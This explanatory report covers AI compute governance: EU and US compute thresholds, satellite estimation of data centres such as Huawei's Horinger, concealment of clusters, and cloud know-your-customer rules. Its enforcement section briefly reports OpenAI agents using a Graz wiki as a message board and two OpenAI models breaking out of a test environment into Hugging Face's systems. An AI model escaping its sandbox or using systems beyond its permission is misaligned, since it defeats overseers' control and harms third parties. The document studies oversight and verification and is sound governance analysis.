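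California's SB 1047 would have used a fixed threshold for modified models, not a fraction of the original training compute, as described in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, first published in the *George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*. A covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have counted as a new covered model. For an original trained with 10²⁶ operations, that threshold is 30% of the original compute, close to the European third. For one trained with 10²⁷, it is 3%, while the European rule would still require 33%.

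### European enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, and the unit responsible had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, had about 40 people working on AI safety, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

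The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor models after release. It separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright. The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that some developers got no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

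The duty to report incidents has also had some effect. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report. The Commission would not say when it received the report (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The date matters because the law requires reports "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

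A Commission spokesman said the next day that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before ordering a company to act, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue, in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

A more serious gap appeared in July, when two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. The AI Act generally exempts testing before release, so it was unclear how far the law applied. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) traces the problem to the law's definitions, which exclude models used for research and development before they reach the market. Most of the duties therefore arguably don't apply yet to such a model, even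 if it is far above 10²⁵ operations. Heim and Koessler had valued compute partly because regulators can use it before a model is finished. The EU used it this way for notification, but tied most of the other duties to a model's arrival on the market.

### The argument over 10²⁵

The Commission must adjust the threshold as technology changes, and can do so without reopening the whole law. In July 2025 the regulatory news service MLex reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to contest their classification. The Commission planned to brief member states that September.

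Progress since then has been slow. The Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis (*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). But Bertuzzi wrote in April that it still had not committed to a change, although experts and governments had urged one (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). An amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses by 12 to 16 months. It rolled back nothing already in force, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, so it left in place the 10²⁵ presumption, which had applied since August 2025.

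There are arguments for both raising and lowering the EU's compute threshold. The law defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the best models of the day. As those models improve, a model trained with just over 10²⁵ operations falls further behind and its developer has a better case for exemption, which suggests the threshold should rise. But better methods also let developers reach any fixed level of danger with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. The EU uses this single number both to watch the leading companies, which requires raising it over time, and to catch every model able to help with a serious cyberattack, which requires lowering it.

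### SB 1047 and the veto

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train, and a state agency could have changed the compute threshold starting in 2027. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an independent auditor every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties.

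Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and the threshold was central to his stated reasons. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, so a large model would have faced strict standards even for basic tasks.

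Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, answered that the governor was criticising it both for doing too little and for doing too much. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues that because training a leading model costs millions of dollars, a compute threshold lets regulators concentrate on potentially dangerous systems without burdening small companies, universities and individual researchers. Like Heim and Koessler, the article recommends using a threshold only as a first filter, with a way to update it.

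Newsom was right that small models can be dangerous, but the veto did nothing about them. A law covering small models would also have applied to many of the smaller developers that SB 1047 did not cover. The objection about context is weaker for the harms the bill addressed, because someone who steals a model's parameters can use them for something the developer never intended. Heim and Koessler would leave harms such as discrimination in hiring mainly to rules about particular uses, whatever the size of the model.

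A better objection comes from Heim and Koessler's own advice that a crude measure should trigger only light, provisional duties. SB 1047 used the same measure as Biden's order but required much more than reports. Its ban on release still depended on the danger a model posed, not on the number of operations used to train it.

### SB 53, the RAISE Act and federal pre-emption

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. It keeps the 10²⁶ threshold but mostly requires disclosure. Any developer above the threshold must publish a report when it releases a new model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.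 Anthropic published its framework in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect.

SB 53 counts the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, along with that used for the original training run. Someone who builds on another developer's model therefore has to include the compute used to make that model. This count is more complete than one based on pre-training alone, but a company that slightly modifies a very large open-weight model could exceed the threshold. The revenue test spares most such companies the heavier duties. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

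Huxiu describes SB 53 as part of a move by American states towards regulating training itself, and mentions an Illinois measure that lists development as a trigger. It adds that the main disclosure duties still begin at deployment, so these laws share some of Europe's difficulty with unreleased models.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, a rare attempt to address copying in the definition itself. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments, including the $500 million revenue test, that brought it closer to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has no enforcement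 record yet.

The federal government has tried to stop states from writing rules like these. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so pre-emption depends on Congress or the courts. In September 2026 Huxiu was still discussing SB 53 as a working law.

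### How many models cross the lines

In April 2025, Kumar and Manning estimated that about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, up from a handful the previous July. Their median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 such models, and 81 above 10²⁶ (with a 90% range of 45 to 148). These forecasts depend on several assumptions about how developers will use compute.

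Kumar and Manning started with the total compute available for AI. One estimate put its growth at 3.4-fold a year, while the historical record of training runs suggested 6.3-fold. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight and got 4.1-fold. They assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern in 296 notable models from 2017 to 2023. In that pattern, models ten times larger together received 8 to 12.6 times as much compute.

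This pattern explains why the number of models above a fixed threshold climbs quickly. If models ten times larger get about ten times the compute in total, each tenfold band of size contains roughly as many models as the next. Each time the largest training run grows tenfold, the range above the threshold gains another band. A threshold that moved with the largest run would avoid this. Kumar and Manning expect only 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run.

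The forecast has errors in both directions. It probably misses some smaller models, because its data include only notable ones, and it leaves out companies that become providers by modifying someone else's model. But it also counts models that developers may never offer in Europe.

If the number of models grows at a steady rate from the April 2025 count to the median forecasts for 2028, about 60 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP and about 10 will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by December 2026. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold in the coming months, which is consistent with that growth but too vague to test the forecast. An exact count is difficult because closed developers don't disclose their training compute. If the 2028 median for the European threshold is right and the AI Office's safety unit stays at about 40 people, the unit will have roughly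 four models per staff member.

### A trigger or a verdict

Heim and Koessler judged in 2024 that both Biden's order and the EU AI Act mostly used thresholds as they recommended. The order asked developers for information. The EU Act also requires them to reduce risks, but Heim and Koessler thought the detailed codes of practice could match the measures to each model's test results, and developers could contest the presumption. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are also close to their advice, since crossing the threshold mainly obliges a developer to explain its practices. None of the five treats a large amount of training compute as proof that a model is dangerous.

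The American rules come closer to the strong claim in how they treat models below the threshold. Regulators in California and New York cannot extend the rules to a smaller model because of alarming test results, whereas the European Commission can. That power is the EU law's main protection against distilled models and models that use a lot of compute at inference, which a threshold based on training compute can miss. But the Commission has to find out about such a model before it can designate it. Narrow biological models are a bigger gap. Biden's order had a separate threshold for them, but none of the other four sets of rules does.

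## Can large AI data centres be found and measured from outside?

President Biden's order and the EU AI Act both relied on companies to count their own training compute. A government that doubts a company's count, or wants to know what a rival country could train, has to start with what is visible from outside, mostly buildings. Sastry and colleagues expected this to work for the largest sites, because a big AI data centre can cost several billion dollars and its builder has to go through a complicated process to get permits and power. They gave the example of a large Microsoft data centre in Iowa, of the type that OpenAI used to train GPT-4. It probably had a capacity of more than 100 megawatts (MW), and only about 140 data centres of that size existed in 2023.

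AI sites have grown a great deal since early 2024, when Sastry and colleagues wrote of AI supercomputers that drew up to dozens of megawatts. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on 500 of these systems from 2019 to 2025 and found that power needs doubled every year. The largest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 AI chips and needed 300 MW, as much as 250,000 households. If the trend continues, the largest system of 2030 will need 9,000 MW.

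### From cooling fans to chips

The research group Epoch AI runs the most detailed public project to find and measure large AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, its researchers learn of many sites from news reports, company announcements and social media, then look for them in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta data centre, they found Amazon and Microsoft sites they hadn't known about.

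From above, a data centre can look much like a warehouse or a factory. The researchers therefore look for cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The cooling equipment is also the main basis for measurement. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a computer comes out as heat, so the amount of cooling indicates how much power the computers can use. Epoch AI built a statistical model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which estimates a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and width of its fans. The next step is:

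IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power available to the computing equipment. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. The researchers then estimate the number of chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × equipment overhead)

This second overhead, often about 1.74, covers everything else in and around the servers, such as memory and networking. The researchers usually don't know which chips a site contains, so they infer the type from estimates of what the owner had bought about three months before the site opened. They give the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total speed.

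Permits and company statements provide separate estimates. American data centres normally need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications often include blueprints and the number of buildings planned. Grid operators sometimes announce large new customers. Some companies disclose their chips, as the owner of Colossus 1 and 2 did, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*.

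### How accurate the estimates are

The model's estimate for one building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, can be checked against a permit document. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, which the model uses to calculate a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The permit document gives the capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's standard conversions, that is 48,160 cooling tons of 4,396 watts each, or 211.7 MW, so the estimate was less than 1% too low.

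Epoch AI's model almost exactly matched the true cooling capacity in the two cases where Epoch AI could obtain it. In the other cases, Epoch AI had to compare the model's estimates with less direct figures, such as one based on the number of chips, and the estimates were between 77% and 118% of those figures. These results probably make the model look more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI tuned it on the same reference figures. A further analysis suggests that 80% of Epoch AI's estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

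Combining several sources can narrow the range. For OpenAI and Oracle's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates, from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI at first calculated 1,500 MW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. That figure was obviously too high for a building of that size, but a smaller mistake of the same kind might have gone unnoticed. The cooling model also does not cover Amazon's standard data centre, which has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

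By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. It calculated this by comparing the compute at the listed sites with total chip sales. The rest is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites, has looked mostly in the United States, and generally leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. It also says that the database lacks many sites below 100 MW, which together could hold a significant amount of compute.

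Estimates for China vary much more. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, report that published figures for the country's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. They mapped more than 1,000 sites building by building for the research firm SemiAnalysis and estimated the total at over 24,000 MW, compared with 56,000 MW in the United States. Both totals include data centres that aren't used for AI. They attribute the confusion to the fact that the largest tenant doesn't file American-style annual reports, several of the biggest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange, and most of the documents are in Chinese.

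### Huawei's site at Horinger

Cottier and Bye (2026) applied the method outside the United States, to Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, they estimated that the campus had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the North zone because it has far fewer cooling towers than the others. Modern AI servers need more cooling because they tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average. The cooling model gave an IT power capacity of 286 MW for the four remaining finished buildings.

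The next step was to work out which buildings were running. A satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a turning fan leaves coloured traces in the image. One image also showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. From these signs, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* concludes that one building was running by June 2025, a second by May 2026 and a third by August 2026. The fourth looked finished but idle. The local government announced that it had passed its completion checks around 23 September. Epoch AI allowed three months for installing servers and expected the building to start running in late December.

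Epoch AI also adjusted for empty racks, using a reported occupancy rate of about 76%, which left about 170 MW for the three running buildings. Assuming four months between sale and use, estimates of Huawei's chip sales suggested that these buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C is about 0.76 times as fast as an H100, and the two types together came to 81,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 has roughly 1.1 million, about 14 times as many.

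The 90% confidence interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or between 3% and 12% of Colossus 2's capacity if the figure for Colossus 2 is right. The occupancy rate is one source of uncertainty, because it describes the whole Horinger New Area and not just Huawei's campus. If every rack in the three buildings were full, the total would be about 107,000 H100-equivalents, or 9% of Colossus 2. The type of chip is another source of uncertainty, because satellite images don't show it. Cottier and Bye compared their estimate with Huawei's total sales to check that it was plausible, and found that Horinger would have used about 11% of all 910C chips. This makes an absurd overestimate less likely, but the check isn't independent, because the estimate itself relied partly on sales figures.

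None of these uncertainties would bring Horinger close to Colossus 2. But the comparison covers only one site in each country, so it can't by itself show how many AI chips China has. Cottier and Bye found two other Chinese data centres that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Power alone would not have been enough to compare the compute of two sites. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives that site 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents, or about 840 per megawatt. Horinger has about 480 per megawatt, so an analyst who assumed its chips were as efficient as Google's would have overestimated its compute by about three-quarters.

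Huawei did not hide the Horinger campus. Land clearing began in October 2023 after an official ceremony, and the company's own documents describe the servers there. Horinger is therefore good evidence that outsiders can measure a large site in China, but weak evidence that they could find one its owner wanted to hide.

### From megawatts to a training run

Once analysts have estimated a site's chips, they can calculate how large a training run it could support. Sastry and colleagues' example was a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips. Nvidia puts eight of these chips in a system that draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs 2,500 systems and 25.5 MW. Suppose that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and that training uses 40% of this speed. Together the chips then perform 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is:

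8 × 10¹⁸ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This cluster would pass the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about two weeks, and the American threshold of 10²⁶ in just under five months. The table shows results for other cluster sizes under the same assumptions.

| Cluster, in H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 8 years |
| 20,000 | 6 × 10²⁵ | 145 days |
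| 81,000 (Horinger) | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 36 days |
| 1.1 million (Colossus 2) | 3.4 × 10²⁷ | under 3 days |

These figures are rough upper limits on what each site could train, and they don't show that it trained anything. A site's owner might use it only to answer users' questions, or divide it among many customers. The true limits could also be twice as high, because an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI believes most leading training runs now use. A developer could also exceed the limit for one site by combining several.

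Analysts also need to know whether a power figure covers only the servers or the whole site. The 25.5 MW in the example covers only the servers. With Epoch AI's usual allowances for other computing equipment and for cooling, the whole site would need 35 to 41 MW. Someone who saw a power contract for 41 MW and assumed that it all went to the servers would overestimate the number of chips by about 60%.

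### Hidden sites

A cluster's size mainly determines how easily its owner could hide it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 1,000 H100-equivalents draw about 1 MW, and that an outside observer could not identify such a site from its power use. Between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres worldwide are at least that large, and an investigator would also have to rule out large hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses. For sites above 10 MW, the paper cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres, which is probably too low but much more manageable to check.

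A state could power a data centre without using the public grid. As *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out, 100,000 H100 chips need about 130 MW, and the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts. The computing that chips deliver per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year, so a cluster of any given speed is becoming easier to hide. If that growth continues for five years, a cluster as fast as 100,000 H100s will need only about 12 MW. The largest sites, however, are becoming easier to find. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

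*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a data centre on the seabed could support training runs on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, but only under demanding conditions. It would be much easier to detect during construction than afterwards, because few companies make suitable pressure vessels and ship-tracking systems follow the ships that lay power cables. According to the study, underground sites would be much easier to maintain, and an ordinary-looking industrial building would be even easier to set up, because trucks and staff could come and go without attracting attention.

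Infrared images might reveal a disguised site by its heat, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests combining them with customs records and data on electricity use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds inspections and records from suppliers of specialised equipment, but says that several of these methods would work poorly against an owner with strong operational security. An owner could also hide chips in a known data centre. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how staff could keep them in secret rooms or move them during a visit so that inspectors don't see them.

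Military sites pose a political problem as well as a technical one. Barnett warns that some states might have many AI chips in sensitive military data centres and be unwilling to let anyone track them. Even a state with nothing to hide could then struggle to convince its rivals of that.

Sastry and colleagues knew of no underground AI supercomputer in February 2024. The underwater study of September 2026 assesses what a state could build and how others might notice. The absence of a known case would be weak evidence that none exists, because a well-hidden site would not appear in public records. Analysts also cannot find a hidden site by subtracting the chips at known sites from the total sold. Epoch AI's database could cover anything from 30% to 79% of the world's AI compute, and a secret cluster several times the size of Horinger would fall within that margin of error.

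## Can outsiders tell which models are being trained?

Satellite images and power permits can show that a large cluster exists. An overseer might also want to know whether the cluster is training a model or answering users' questions, and if it is training, which model.

Chips use electricity and give off heat whether they are training a model or running a finished one. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a customer could use the same rented chips over the same period: one large training run, several small ones, or a finished model serving the public. The building would look much the same in all three cases. The model's identity is even harder to discover, because it depends on code and data inside the machines. Two models of the same size and design, one trained on novels and the other on virus genomes, could put almost identical demands on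 the hardware.

### What outsiders knew about four models

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, and the public learned from DeepSeek's own technical report how the model was trained. The company used a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections, made for the Chinese market. At the H100's power rating, the servers holding these chips would need about 2.6 MW, and the whole site about 4 MW. That is well below 10 MW, the size above which there are few enough possible sites to check. If any government knew about the run beforehand, it did not say so publicly.

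Once the report was out, anyone could estimate the training compute. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the 6 × N × D rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The report also lists about 2.66 million chip-hours for pre-training, which comes to 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP under the previous section's assumptions about chip speed. The two estimates agree to within 20%, but both rely on DeepSeek's figures, which leave out earlier experiments.

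DeepSeek made its reasoning model, R1, by training V3 further. It released a preview in November 2024 and the full model in January 2025, but did not disclose the compute until September 2025, in a paper in *Nature*. The extra training used 512 chips for a total of about 147,000 chip-hours, roughly 5% of V3's total. An observer looking for huge clusters would have been even less likely to notice this run than the one for V3.

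Outsiders knew far more about Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2024, seven months before the release, Musk announced that training had started on 100,000 H100 chips at the Colossus site in Memphis. He had already said that xAI would use those chips for Grok 3. Outsiders could confirm that the site existed, but they had to take Musk's word for what xAI was training there. xAI did not publish the number of training tokens, so the compute has to be estimated from the number of chips and the length of the run. If all 100,000 chips were used throughout, they would have performed about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, or about 6 × 10²⁶ in 180 days.

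The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5, a predecessor of the GLM-5.2 model that AISI tested, in February 2026. A few days earlier, the model had appeared as "Pony Alpha" on OpenRouter, a website that offers many companies' models, and some users correctly guessed that it came from Z.ai. By then, Z.ai had finished the main training run. The company reported 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion tokens, which implies about 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training compute, or two-thirds of the European threshold. The true total is higher because this estimate leaves out later training.

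In all four cases, the public learned what the developer was training because the developer chose to reveal it. That counts against the strong claim that outsiders can work this out, but not against the modest claim about finding the largest sites, because V3's cluster was far from the largest and people knew about Colossus. The open-weight developers published enough for a good estimate of compute, but only after the run, which is too late for a regulator that wants to step in beforehand.

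### Asking cloud providers who their customers are

Governments could instead ask the companies that rent out chips. Banks already have to verify who their customers are and report suspicious ones, a practice known as "know your customer". *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed similar duties for cloud providers, covering any customer whose total compute reached roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they could calculate this total without looking at customers' code.

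The provider would then verify the company, its directors and the people who ultimately owned it, and ask in general terms what the compute was for. It would keep watching for changes, such as usage that looked like training from a customer that had said it was running a finished model. It would also report customers who matched a government "high-risk" profile, for example because their funding was unclear or they wanted far more compute than the leading models of the day had needed. Egan and Heim preferred this to blocking Chinese customers altogether, because cloud access, unlike an exported chip, can be withdrawn at any time.

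The history of banking suggests two problems. American regulators did not enforce bank reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000. Customers also learned to split large payments to stay below the reporting limit. Egan and Heim expected AI developers to try something similar by dividing a project among accounts or providers. Providers would need to share information to notice this, but US competition law might restrict what they could share.

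The Commerce Department proposed a rule along these lines in January 2024 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests*, 2024). American cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report any foreigner who used their services to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The identity checks would have covered far more than AI. Heim and colleagues mention criticism that such checks would do little against cyberattacks, invade customers' privacy and put American providers at a disadvantage. For AI, they wanted a narrower rule that applied only to very large users but included American ones.

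The proposal rested on a 2021 presidential order on cyberattacks and on Executive Order 14110, Biden's order on AI, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*. Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI rules, still described the proposal as unfinished, based on a copy from that March. The cyberattack order outlasted the AI order. A March notice in the Federal Register (2026) records the revocation of the AI order but not of the cyberattack order. The government may therefore still have a basis for the identity checks, but it has lost the one for reports on AI training.

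Since then, the United States has mostly dealt with cloud customers through export controls. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) allows some chip sales to China only if the buyer rigorously checks its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended such checks to data centres worldwide that use controlled American chips. These data centres must find out who owns their customers, and they need a licence to provide "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

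Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is roughly 750 of these chips. V3's cluster would have been almost three times the limit if DeepSeek had rented the chips from a data centre that the rule covers. The limit also applies to the combined total for data centres networked to work as a single system, which makes it harder to avoid by splitting a job between sites.

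The November rule requires more knowledge about Chinese customers than the 2024 proposal did, but it doesn't require reports on training runs. It mainly concerns where a customer is based and how much compute it uses. Systems that recommend products or posts need no licence, but a data centre relying on that exemption has to know something about what its customer is running. The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would let American providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

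None of these measures would have told the US government about V3 or Grok 3, because DeepSeek and xAI trained them on their own clusters. Heim and colleagues had anticipated this problem and argued that companies should not escape oversight by treating their compute as internal. But a developer that reports on its own data centre doesn't provide an independent check, and the US government can't require a Chinese company to report on a cluster in China.

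### What the hardware reveals about a job

A provider that knows who a customer is still has to work out what the customer is doing. Heim and colleagues examined the data that providers already hold, using privacy policies and six interviews with providers between October 2023 and February 2024.

| Data | Does the provider collect it? | What it helps to show | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
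| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who the customer is | Much of it |
| Chips rented and hours used | Yes | The most compute a job could have used | Hardly or not at all |
| Power use and network traffic in the cluster | Yes | Type of job and amount of compute | To some extent, probably by slowing the job |
| Activity inside each server | Some providers do | Type of job and amount of compute | To some extent, probably by slowing the job |
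| Code and training data | No | Which model, trained on what | Not applicable |

Billing records are probably the most reliable evidence. They put an upper limit on any single training run, because a customer can't have put more operations into one model than it used in total. A provider can therefore rule out nearly all its customers as having trained a very large model on its chips. It can't infer a single large run from a high total, because the customer might have run many small jobs or left some chips idle.

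To tell training from inference, the provider would look at how the chips behave. Heim and colleagues expected the largest training runs of 2024 to keep tens of thousands of chips working at a fairly steady rate. The chips would exchange data with each other in regular patterns, and the cluster would have little contact with the internet. A public inference service would normally exchange data with its users constantly.

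Researchers have tested whether software can recognise such patterns. One group used records of more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and its software identified with 95% accuracy which of ten kinds of model a job involved. Tests on other kinds of scientific computing were about as accurate, including some that used only power measurements. Hardware data therefore contains useful information, but the software was choosing from a short list of known types and did not have to find out which company's next model was in training.

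The tests were also easier than a cloud provider's task would be. Heim and colleagues point out that the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, with more uniform software and fewer types of hardware than a commercial provider handles. Even a 5% error rate could be too high. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 are very large training runs, and its software misclassifies about 5% of each kind. It would flag nine or ten of the training runs, along with about 50 other jobs. Heim and colleagues propose reducing false alarms by looking only at customers with enough chips for such a run, asking them what they were doing, and investigating unclear cases.

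A training run is harder to identify when the customer wants to hide it, because the customer can change how the job behaves. Disguising a job would probably slow it down, and billing records would still show how many chips the customer had rented. The provider might then know that a very large job had taken place but not what kind. Checking which data or model a customer used would require either access to confidential material or chips that can prove a fact about a job without revealing the rest. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested the use of such chips commercially.

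### Training across many sites

All these methods become less useful if a developer doesn't need one large cluster. In ordinary training, thousands of chips work on different pieces of data and exchange results after every small step, so they all keep the same version of the model. This takes very fast connections, so developers put the chips close together. In low-communication training, each site works on its own copy for many steps before the sites combine their changes. If they combine changes every 100 steps, the traffic between them falls about 100-fold.

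*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a saving of about that size and notes that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. One was INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect trained on a trillion tokens in 2024. In 2026, Lidin and colleagues trained Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The table compares these runs with the ones above, using the same estimation methods.

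| Model | How the developer trained it | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 5 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek V3 | Single cluster | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Grok 3 | Single cluster | 3 × 10²⁶ or more |

Covenant-72B took about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1. But Grok 3 took at least 600 times as much as Covenant-72B, and developers have since built much larger clusters than the one xAI used for it. V3, a strong Chinese model from 2024, took only about seven times as much as Covenant-72B. Training runs over the internet are therefore far smaller than the largest runs, but fairly close in size to the one that produced V3.

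Training over the internet is harder to detect only if each site is small, because observers can still find giant data centres that are linked together. By the previous section's figures, a cluster of 1,000 H100s draws too little power to stand out and would need eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations, a fixed legal threshold. Eight such clusters could already reach it in one year if linking them caused no loss of efficiency. Matching the world's largest runs would still take far more sites, since about 270 of these clusters would need a year to do what Colossus 2 could do in 90 days. Long-distance training does lose some efficiency, and someone would still have to buy all the chips.

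Some researchers have suggested limiting the speed of the connections between chips, so that small clusters could not easily combine. Low-communication training methods weaken that idea because they need less speed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also discusses Mueller, a critic who regards AI compute as "just distributed computing" and considers governing it unrealistic because that would require control of all such computing. Run sizes so far don't support so strong a conclusion, because the best models still come from large clusters. However, the paper warns that large runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade if distributed training keeps growing.

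### Barnett's closing window

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks what would happen if governments wanted to stop the most dangerous AI development but no longer could. The plan under discussion is an international ban on training above a set amount of compute. States would move all but their smallest clusters into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and let rivals check their compliance. The ban would work only if dangerous models need large clusters and governments know where those clusters are.

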